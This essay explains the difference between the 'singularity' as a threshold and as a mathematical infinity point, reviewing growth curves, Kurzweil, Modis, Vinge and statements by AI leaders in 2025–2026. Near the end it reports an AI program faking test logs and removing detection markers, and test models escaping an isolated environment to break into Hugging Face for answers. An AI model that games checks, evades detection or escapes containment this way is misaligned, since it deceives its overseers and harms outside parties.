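# The Singularity and the Infinity Point: Two Ideas in the Debate on Accelerating Technological Change

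## The two ideas and the growth curves behind them

Writers on the future of technology use "the singularity" to mean very fast technological change that transforms human affairs. They usually place it within a few decades and expect it to begin when machines become better than people at research. Mathematicians use the same word for a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. A forecast such as "the singularity will come around 2035" can therefore mean either that machines will take over invention at about that time or that a curve fitted to past growth reaches infinity in 2035.

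Both readings are in use. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) can only refer to an event, since no quantity became infinite in July 2026. The year 2035 comes from Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity*, an article by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who extended a curve of past world population until it reached infinity. The same article credits Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who brought "the singularity" into use, with the view that the doubling time of knowledge will fall to zero. Vinge's well-known 1993 essay on the singularity contains no such calculation. Heylighen's article shifts from one meaning to the other, as much of the literature does.

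"Infinity point" is a less ambiguous name for the mathematical idea. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff introduced the term in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) for the date at which the research community in his equations becomes infinitely large. Most writers use "singularity" for both ideas.

### Four notions behind one word

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings of "singularity" and remarked that many writers combine several of them. Four notions are enough to follow the arguments about growth.

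The most concrete of these is a threshold, the time when machines become better than people at research. The British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that such machines could design still better machines, and he called the resulting chain of improvements an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this explosion as the word's core meaning, whether or not anything goes to infinity. Machines can cross the threshold without progress speeding up. In Sandberg's example, human ability stays level while machine ability starts very low and rises by the same amount every year. Machine ability passes human ability on a definite date, and people who only notice differences near the human range will find the crossing sudden.

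A prediction horizon is the date beyond which people today cannot say what will happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the word "singularity", has explained his use of it this way. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see. Density at that boundary is finite, so on his account infinity is irrelevant. The horizon is still a vague notion. Tim Tyler objects in his essay *The Singularity is Nonsense* that foresight does not fail on any particular date, because some things are unpredictable a few seconds ahead and others are predictable over billions of years. This is a fair objection to putting a year on the horizon, but it does not count against the threshold.

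An infinity point is the finite date at which a quantity in a growth model exceeds every finite level. It is a property of the model's equation, so what we can learn from it about the world depends on how long the equation holds. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mark where equations stop being valid. He granted that "infinity is a bit high" and instead forecast growth of at least a hundredfold. Sandberg thinks that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is unsure whether anyone in the field believes it will really happen.

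Unbounded growth is growth that eventually passes every finite level, with or without an infinity point. For example, a bank account that earns 1 percent a year will pass any finite sum if it stays open long enough, but it will never hold an infinite amount.

An argument meant to refute one of these ideas can easily refute only the other. Sandberg complains that the name "singularity" has led people to assume a mathematical singularity and then ignore the whole subject as unphysical. But a proof that nothing can become infinite would not settle whether machines will outdo people at research.

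The reverse mistake is to assume that an infinity must be momentous. Ord's example is a machine rated by its mean time between failures. When it stops making mistakes, that number becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only reached 100 percent. Something similar applies to the measurements of METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* fitted curves that, in the versions that seemed reasonable, reached infinite task length between November 2025 and November 2026. It added that this would not yet be a technological singularity, since it would only mean that AI could do whatever a professional software engineer can. A reader then showed that an exponential curve fits the data better when the same method is used for both curves, and the author agreed, which left the post with no good evidence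 for an infinity date.

### Five kinds of growth

Whether a model has an infinity point depends on how its growth speeds up. The growing quantity, A, may be a population, an economy's output or the speed of computers. Its rate of change at a given moment is dA/dt, and k is a constant.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so dA/dt = k. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, so dA/dt = kA, and A always takes the same time to double. An economy that grows at 3 percent a year doubles about every 23 years.

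In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially, or nearly so, as it does under a rule such as dA/dt = kA log A. Hyperbolic growth follows from a stronger feedback. In the simplest case, dA/dt = kA², a quantity twice as large grows four times as fast. Heylighen describes a convenient way to recognise this case, which is to plot 1/A against time and check whether the points fall along a straight line. A becomes infinite on the date when the line reaches zero.

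Logistic growth has a ceiling, K. It follows dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), so the relative growth rate falls as A approaches K, and the curve is S-shaped.

In the table all five quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after two years. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
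| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | infinity point | 4.0 |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | no value | 14 |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | a number with 308 digits | no value | 92 |

The hyperbolic quantity is smaller than the exponential one after a year. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, point out that this is typical and that a hyperbola can rise more slowly than an exponential for most of its course, overtaking it only towards the end. By year 20, the value in the double exponential column is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is finite then and at every later date.

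### Infinitely many doublings in four years

The hyperbolic column follows the formula A = 4/(4 − t), where t is time in years. Its first doubling takes 2 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about what could cause such a series. In his scenario, computer designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are programs running on those computers. Once the speed has doubled, they do the same work in one calendar year, and after the next doubling, in six months.

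The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years. The first doubling takes 2 years, which leaves 2 years before year 4. The second takes 1 year, which leaves 1 year. The time left always equals the length of the doubling just finished, and the next doubling takes half that long, so it uses up half of the time left. Every doubling therefore ends before year 4, and because there is always time for another, A passes any given level before then.

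Sornette and Cauwels work through a slower case, a population of two that starts out growing at 2 percent a year and whose growth rate doubles every time the population does. The doublings take 34.65 years, 17.33 years, 8.66 years and so on. These times add up to 69.3 years, which is when the population reaches the infinity point. They compare this sum to Zeno's paradox of the arrow that must always cover half of the remaining distance. The arrow still arrives because infinitely many shrinking times can have a finite total.

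Nearly all of the growth happens at the end. In the four-year example, A is about 1,460 times its starting value one day before the infinity point. The exponential quantity in the table also reaches that level, in year 21. The rest of A's growth has to happen in the last 24 hours, with doublings that take hours, then seconds, then less time than any physical process needs. A hyperbola can therefore describe a quantity well for years and still be wrong about the final day.

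Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it has no infinity point, however high its percentage rate. If each doubling takes 2 years, ten doublings take 20 years and a thousand take 2,000 years. Only finitely many doublings fit before any given date, so the quantity grows without bound but is still finite on every date.

Shrinking doubling times are not sufficient either. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, says that a literal singularity requires the doubling time to go to zero, and that ordinary faster-than-exponential growth does not produce one. The double exponential column shows why. Its doublings take 2 years, 1.17 years, 0.83 years, 0.64 years and so on, approaching zero. But they shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit, so the quantity is still finite at every date. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date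 only if all its doublings together take a finite time, and calculus has an exact test for this.

### Knees and ceilings

The "knee" that people often see in an exponential curve, where it seems to turn from flat to steep, is an artifact of the graph's scale. If a quantity doubles every two years, a 20-year plot on ordinary graph paper appears to turn upward at about year 14. On a 40-year plot, with the vertical scale adjusted to fit, the first 20 years look flat and the turn appears at about year 34. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) objects to Kurzweil's talk of a knee because the bend moves whenever the vertical scale changes. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, the curve is a straight line and the bend disappears.

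Kurzweil accepts that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but he replies that equal doublings can have very unequal consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Three doublings from 10 million nodes to 80 million changed a great deal more. He is right, but his example also shows that the important date on an exponential depends on something outside the curve, namely what people or machines can do once the quantity reaches some threshold. The equation of a hyperbola, by contrast, gives a special date whatever A measures.

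Growth curves are also hard to read because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. In the logistic rule, the braking factor is 1 − A/K. While A is a small fraction of the ceiling K, this factor is close to 1, so growth approximately follows the exponential rule dA/dt = kA. Modis calculated that the matching exponential is only 11 percent above the S-curve when the S-curve has reached 10 percent of its ceiling, 15 percent above it at 13 percent of the ceiling, and twice as high at the halfway mark.

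Real data contain errors, so a gap of 11 percent is easy to miss. Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did. The two fits diverged only when production had reached about a fifth of his estimated ceiling.

Modis concluded that the exponentials in Kurzweil's book must also level off, and fairly soon. He reckons that a growth process begins to have a serious impact on society at around a tenth of its ceiling, which would leave room for roughly another tenfold increase. The mathematics of the S-curve does not support that estimate, because the ceiling could be anywhere above the present level and is almost impossible to determine from early data. Ord similarly points out that a hyperbola can be the early part of a curve that later flattens. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting level, a hyperbola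 could describe most of the growth correctly and go wrong only near the top.

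## Accelerating change as a reading of history

Kurzweil bases his forecast of a singularity on the claim that technological progress has been speeding up for as long as technology has existed. He holds that biological evolution sped up in the same way before that, and that whatever caused the acceleration is still at work. Critics have disputed nearly every part of this argument, including the list of events used to support it.

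### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) calls the pattern the "law of accelerating returns" and says it begins with feedback. Each stage of an evolutionary process yields better methods, which help produce the next stage, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones. The speed and cost-effectiveness of the technology therefore grow exponentially. Success also attracts more spending, which raises the growth rate itself.

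Kurzweil grants that every "paradigm", his word for a basic approach to a problem, follows an S-curve and eventually stalls. He argues that a new paradigm then takes over and growth as a whole continues. His main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. By his figures, calculating speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

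The essay includes a mathematical model in which V is computing power per dollar and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to V, so dW/dt = cW and knowledge grows exponentially. He then adds spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate. The equation becomes dW/dt = cNW, and because the growth rate of knowledge, cN, now rises exponentially, knowledge grows double exponentially. (His printed solution contains an error and simplifies to an exponential of t², but the curve he fits to twentieth-century machines is a true double exponential.) The fitted curve gives roughly 10²⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045, and its value is finite in every year.

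The model has no infinity point because spending in it depends only on time. In the verbal version of the law, spending grows because computers get better. If spending (N) were proportional to knowledge (W), the equation would be dW/dt = cW², the hyperbolic rule, and knowledge would become infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil's verbal version can therefore describe a stronger feedback than his equations include.

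Kurzweil applies the law of accelerating returns well beyond computing. He says the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure matches a calculation that applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade, 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024). If the rate doubled smoothly, the total would be about 15,000 years. A larger problem is that there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress".

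### 2029, 2045 and finite growth

Kurzweil has kept his two best-known predicted dates for many years, including in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of him, cites his repeated claim that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029. He puts the singularity in 2045, by which time he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

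Neither date is an infinity point. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that growth will "appear to explode into infinity", at least from the limited viewpoint of people living now. He added that, mathematically, "the growth rates remain finite", though extraordinarily large. The curve would look nearly vertical to someone with an unaided brain, but a person whose thinking had sped up along with the technology could still follow it.

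It is still easy to read an infinity into his forecast, as the historian Michael Bess does in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, by adding steps that Kurzweil did not give. Kurzweil had written in 2005 that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress in the next 14 years and the same amount again in seven. Bess keeps halving the time, to 3.5 years, 1.75 years and so on, until the fifteenth step takes about eight hours, a result he calls absurd. A series like that does reach an infinity point, 28 years after it starts. Ordinary exponential growth has no such point. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, successive twenty-year portions take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth takes nearly a year.

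### The milestone chart

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) uses a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" to extend his evidence to the time before computers. Each point represents a major event, from the origin of life to the personal computer. Its horizontal position shows how long ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The gap between events shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

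A line with this slope means that the wait for the next event is always about the same fraction of the time remaining until the present. If the fraction is one half, an event 8,000 years ago is followed by others 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many events before today. The rate of events therefore grows hyperbolically, although Kurzweil writes of exponential growth. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* likewise describes the equation of the chart's curve as having a mathematical singularity.

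In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) analysed a list of "canonical milestones" that Modis had compiled. They found that the number of milestones per year follows 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year. The formula becomes infinite in 2029. A similar list of biological turning points gave 2027. They do not expect anything infinite to happen in either year. They explain the pattern with a model in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones. The infinity appears only when they treat time as continuous. When the model advances in separate steps, the number of events is finite on every date.

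### Is the singularity always now?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, objected that a chart of this kind always puts the singularity at the time the chart is drawn. His essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* describes how the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line, which had stopped about thirty years short of the present, and the line continued straight to the present day. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to a singularity in 1800.

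Part of this is certainly right. The horizontal axis counts years before the present, and a logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so the chart cannot show the future. Kurzweil agreed in his reply that the line should not be extended into the future. He wrote that the chart only shows that change has accelerated, and that a forecast needs ordinary calendar time on the horizontal axis. This answer is sound, but it means the milestone chart cannot support the 2045 date, which then has to rest on other trends, above all the growth of computing power.

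The Franklin example is weaker than it looks. Suppose events occur in the years 400, 1200, 1600, 1800 and 1900, so that the waits between them halve towards the year 2000. For someone who plots the same list in 1850, the wait after the first event is 55 percent of the time elapsed since it, and the figure rises to 62 percent for the event of 1200 and 80 percent for that of 1600. The plotted line therefore bends, which shows that 1850 is the wrong end date. A fixed list does favour one date over others, which is how Bellina and colleagues could estimate 2029. However, only the last few events help to locate that date, since an event a million years ago cannot narrow it to within a century.

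### Who chose the events?

Those last few events are also the most open to dispute. On Kurzweil's chart, the telephone, electricity and radio share a single point, while the computer and the personal computer have one each. Without a separate point for the personal computer, the final interval would be nearly half a century, from the first computers to the Web.

Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on his choice of events. He plots fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the events scatter around the same sloping line.

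The lists are less independent than they appear. All of these data came from two articles by Modis, as he complained in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). One list reached him without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor posted online for a class. Kurzweil added a fifteenth list, an average of thirteen of the others. Modis counts twelve of the fifteen as independent, and most of those cover only the period their compilers specialised in.

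Twelve lists are still enough to show that the pattern is not peculiar to one compiler, so Kurzweil's reply partly answers the charge of arbitrary choice. It does not address the bias that all the compilers share because they wrote within a few decades of one another and looked back from almost the same point in time.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber measured history in lifetimes of about 80 years, counted back from 2040, in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007). He placed the bow and arrow 256 lifetimes before that date and writing 64 before it, allowing an error of not much more than 10 percent for each event. History seemed to converge around 2040. But in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he also asked whether this impression is only a by-product of how people store the past. He suggested that human memory and history books give equal space to longer and longer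 periods as they go further back.

Selective memory could produce this pattern even if important events happened at a perfectly steady rate. Suppose a history book keeps one event from 10 to 20 years ago, one from 20 to 40 years ago, one from 40 to 80, and so on. The wait from each event to the next will be about half the time from that event to the present. On Kurzweil's chart, the events will form a straight line that ends in the year the book was published. A book written in 1800 by the same rule would give a line that ends in 1800, and Kelly would be right about Franklin after all. Exposing this bias would take lists from other periods, such as 1800 or 1900, rather than more lists from the same one, because if memory produces the pattern, each list should converge on the time it was written.

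Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, answers that the most important events are not forgotten. His curve also depends mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, too recent for anyone to have forgotten a major one. This addresses forgetting, but minor events can also seem important because they are recent. In 2012 Modis recalled someone telling him that Facebook belonged on the list, and he wondered whether anyone in a thousand years would know what it was. In his 2025 table, the latest milestone includes social media alongside AI.

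Memory probably does not explain all of the acceleration, since figures for population and output also show it and do not depend on anyone's choice of events. But we cannot determine from the fifteen lists how much of the chart's steepness comes from history and how much from the way people remember it.

### Modis and the missing milestones

Modis accepts that change has accelerated so far but denies that it will continue to. He extends his S-curve argument to the pace of change itself, which he expects to peak and then decline. Kurzweil replies that a new paradigm replaces each one that stalls. Modis answers that a chain of small S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve, as did the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries. Kurzweil agrees that growth must eventually reach physical limits but does not expect it to do so this century.

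To test the idea on history, Modis gathered 302 events and grouped them into 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the wait until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 are equally important, so that a shorter wait means a larger change. An exponential and an S-curve both fit the past well. They give very different dates for the next five milestones:

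| Milestone | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The fitted curve is exponential in the milestone number, which makes it hyperbolic in time. Each wait between milestones is a little under half the previous one, so the waits add up to a finite total. The fit predicts a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later.

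Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, counted three milestones that should have appeared by then, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and found none. This is good evidence against the infinity date, and it also counts against Kurzweil's milder rule. If milestones came once every 14 years in 1990 and their rate doubled each decade, about seven should have arrived by 2020. Kurzweil could answer that Modis is too strict. Smartphones, deep learning and CRISPR gene editing all spread in those years, and no rule shows that they are all less important than the transistor.

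Modis's predicted ceilings have a poor record too. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 percent of the population to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years. By 2022 well over half the people there were online.

In his 2025 paper, Modis counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, ten years before the 2033 date his S-curve had predicted. He fitted a new curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, drawn partly from a list that ChatGPT supplied and he edited. On this curve, the next milestone comes in 2050–2052 and the rate of change declines from now on. But the last four intervals between milestones in his table shrink from 127 years to 55, 44 and 28, so the slowdown is still only a forecast about the interval that began in 2023.

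In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Whether this adds a milestone depends on how one groups events. Modis groups electricity, the car, the aeroplane and the First World War into one milestone, so he could likewise group the 2026 results with the AI of 2023 and leave the count unchanged. Someone who treats machines that do research as a separate event would add a milestone in 2026, only three years after the last. By Modis's formula, the change that AI brought in 2023 would then be nine or ten times what he forecast, and his declining curve would be wrong. There would still be fewer milestones than the hyperbola predicts, because the formula of Bellina and colleagues implies nearly six between 1995 and the end of 2026.

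Whether history is speeding up or slowing down therefore depends on one choice about how to group events, and no mathematical proof can show which grouping is right. The results of 2026 are much stronger evidence on whether machines are becoming better than people at research.

### The historians' case

Even a perfect list of milestones would only record when things first appeared. The historian David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that we should judge technologies by their use, which often peaks long after their invention. Steam power is associated with the industrial revolution, but it mattered more in 1900 than in 1800. The German army still relied heavily on horses in the Second World War. A chart of use would replace many of Kurzweil's points with long, overlapping spans and show old technologies still in heavy use during periods that we name after new ones.

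Kurzweil offers some evidence about use, noting that the Web reached a quarter of the population in advanced countries within a decade of its beginnings. This shows that a new technology can spread quickly, but not how much it changes people's lives. Someone who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power. It is not obvious that a person born in the 1940s has seen more, although Modis's milestones imply it.

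Bess objects to Kurzweil's view that history is heading towards a fixed end. Kurzweil divides the past and future into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of humans with machines, and the spread of intelligence through the cosmos, which he calls the universe's "ultimate destiny". Bess compares this to the philosophies of Hegel and Teilhard de Chardin, in which history grows towards a set end as an acorn grows into an oak. He argues that only an observer outside history could check such a claim, so it rests on faith. He also finds no sense of tragedy in Kurzweil's account. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended in nuclear war, and Bess concludes that humanity probably has no fixed destiny.

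The biochemist Paul Boyer, whose list is one of the fifteen Kurzweil used, supports Bess here. Modis reports that Boyer also named two future milestones. In the first, human activities devastate species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear. Boyer's list of past milestones fits the same accelerating line as the others, so we cannot tell from the line alone which ending to expect.

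The objection works against the six epochs, and Kurzweil concedes that the singularity will also increase people's power to destroy. It does not work against the forecast for 2029, which has a date and reasonably clear content, so people will be able to see whether it was right.

### The comparison with the end times

Critics have often likened the singularity to religious prophecies of the end of the world. Kelly compares it to the Rapture, when some Christians believe Jesus will return and lift the faithful into heaven alive. Believers expect immortality, repaired bodies and minds full of wisdom in the near future. In Kurzweil's version, Kelly writes, anyone who lives until about 2040 can expect to become immortal through technology.

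The Singularity does resemble a religious story, which may help explain why the idea attracts such devotion. The resemblance is a reason to check whether hope has influenced the predicted date, especially when a forecaster expects to escape death by living to see it. But it is a weak argument against the forecast itself, because a prediction can resemble a religious story and still be true. Warnings of nuclear war resemble an apocalypse too. Unlike believers in the Rapture, Kurzweil also derives his dates from trends in computing, which anyone can compare with later data.

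## The singularity as a near-term event

The forecast of a singularity within people's lifetimes is older than Kurzweil's charts. It goes back to a remark that Stanislaw Ulam attributed to John von Neumann in 1958, I. J. Good's 1965 argument and Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay. All four were mathematicians, but none of their claims depends on a quantity becoming infinite.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

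Von Neumann, who helped found game theory and computer science, died in 1957. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

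The sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. Ulam did not date the conversation, quote from it, or make clear which of them chose the word "singularity". Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft "in haste" to meet a deadline. The remark does not mention thinking machines or a forecast date.

"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. The function e^(1/z), for example, has an essential singularity at zero. As the complex number z nears zero, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value without settling on any of them, instead of simply going to infinity. If von Neumann meant the term this way, he was describing a future that nobody could extrapolate, which is closer to a prediction horizon than to an infinity point. But he could just as well have meant "essential" in the everyday sense.

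Good proposed a cause for such a break in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

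Good's argument is weakest where it moves from better machines to an explosion. He assumes that each successor will be better, but not by how much or how soon. If every generation gained half as much ability as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first. An explosion therefore requires a further premise about the size and timing of the gains, though it does not require an infinite quantity. Good's conclusion that machines would leave human intelligence far behind would hold even if the chain stopped after a few generations, because he defines the first machine as already far ahead.

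I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but his argument does not depend on when the machine is built.

### Vinge's window

Vinge gave the event its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain. He based his dates mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

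Vinge argued by analogy that progress would then become much faster. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals. He used "singularity" to mean the moment when people's existing ways of understanding the world stop working and "a new reality rules".

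Vinge also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about normal progress. He saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would only get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

He did describe "an exponential runaway", but exponential growth has no infinity point. In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) wrote that a singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He compared it to a point in mathematics where some regularity breaks down, and to a place in physics where the rules change.

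The same slides distinguish two speeds. In a "soft takeoff" the transition takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. In a "hard takeoff" it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. Vinge saw reason for hope about a soft takeoff but very little about a hard one.

Vinge also described signs that would suggest he was right or wrong. If the singularity was approaching, automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace more and more quickly. If it was not, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work that further progress required. In 2005 he added two more signs against a singularity, the failure of large software projects and weak demand for new hardware. The speed of individual processors did stall at about that time, but manufacturers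 kept adding computing power by running many processors side by side, and AI has since created enormous demand for it. The failure he described has not occurred, and the period he predicted for the singularity runs until the end of 2030.

### Three schools of thought

By 2007, writers were combining all these ideas freely. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

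| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so people who judge by the recent past expect too little change | Technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist |
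| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts both other schools. On the strong event-horizon view, no such forecast is possible, and on the strong explosion view, the trend would speed up once machines were doing the work. These two strong views also conflict with each other, because the claim that machines will rapidly improve to the limits of physics is a prediction about a period that the event-horizon view treats as unpredictable.

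The strong event-horizon claim is the hardest of the three to defend, because a person can know an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. Its supporters argue that a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move. This is true of individual moves, but even a beginner can predict that Deep Blue will win.

Yudkowsky adds a premise that Good left out of his version of the explosion, that each improvement in intelligence must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. He compares this to nuclear fission, where a chain reaction keeps going only if each split atom causes more than one other to split. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.9 more, one improvement leads to ten in all and the chain dies out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone has about 117 improvements. When the rounds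 are equally long, this growth is exponential, so even a runaway chain need not have an infinity point.

Yudkowsky also dismisses definitions of the singularity that have no further implications. For example, an old FAQ by the Extropians, a futurist group, defined it as the time when technology develops fastest. He asks what would make that moment interesting apart from its definition. The same question applies to several statements technology leaders made in 2025 and 2026.

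### Altman's "Gentle Singularity"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the essay "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025. Futurism's *Gary's Jawed* quotes its claim that "humanity is close to building digital superintelligence". Altman argued that the change would be gradual, with each new AI ability soon becoming routine, which in Vinge's terms is a very soft takeoff.

Altman was careful not to overstate how much AI was improving itself. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Altman wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished this from an AI system updating its own code entirely by itself.

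He also wrote that humanity had passed the event horizon. Fortune (2025) compared this claim with the behaviour of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental AI program that rewrites its own code and sometimes faked test logs. When its developers tried to train it to stop, the faking declined in many cases, but in others the program removed the markers used to detect it. The developers caught this because the program could not alter their record of every change. A kind of self-modification had therefore begun by 2025, though under close human supervision.

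### The declarations of 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was the most cautious of the leaders who used the word "singularity" in 2026, treating it as a threshold that still lay ahead. According to Shivam, he said on 20 May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He described the progress of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal.

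In July OpenAI disclosed a serious security failure. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, OpenAI had reduced two models' safety refusals for a test of their hacking skills. During the test, the models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers.

Elon Musk wrote on X on 22 July, "We are in the Singularity," in reply to a post about recent advances in AI, including the break-in. He had said something similar in January. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* says that he also pointed to mathematical problems that AI had solved. The mathematics is evidence about whether machines are becoming better than people at research, whereas the break-in is about whether people can control them. Musk did not say which he meant by the singularity.

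Altman's podcast interview came out three days later. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, and recalled that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had discussed the idea over lunch without taking it seriously. ABC News explained the word as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, but Altman's reported remarks include no definition or new evidence. He may have been repeating his 2025 essay's claim that a gradual process had begun, or going well beyond it to claim that AI now improves itself without people.

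Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a much fuller account on 17 October, in a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defines the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. His examples include AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely.

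Clark borrowed from all three schools. He quoted Vinge on superhuman intelligence and called the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", but his own definition is closest to accelerating change, since AI could speed up science without being smarter than people at everything. His examples show that AI can do frontier research, but not how much faster science as a whole is moving. His only measure of speed was that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, which does not necessarily mean they make ten times as many discoveries.

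Clark has a stake in the claim, as he acknowledges when he describes himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it. Outsiders can check most of his examples, though, so it would be unfair to dismiss the lecture because of that stake.

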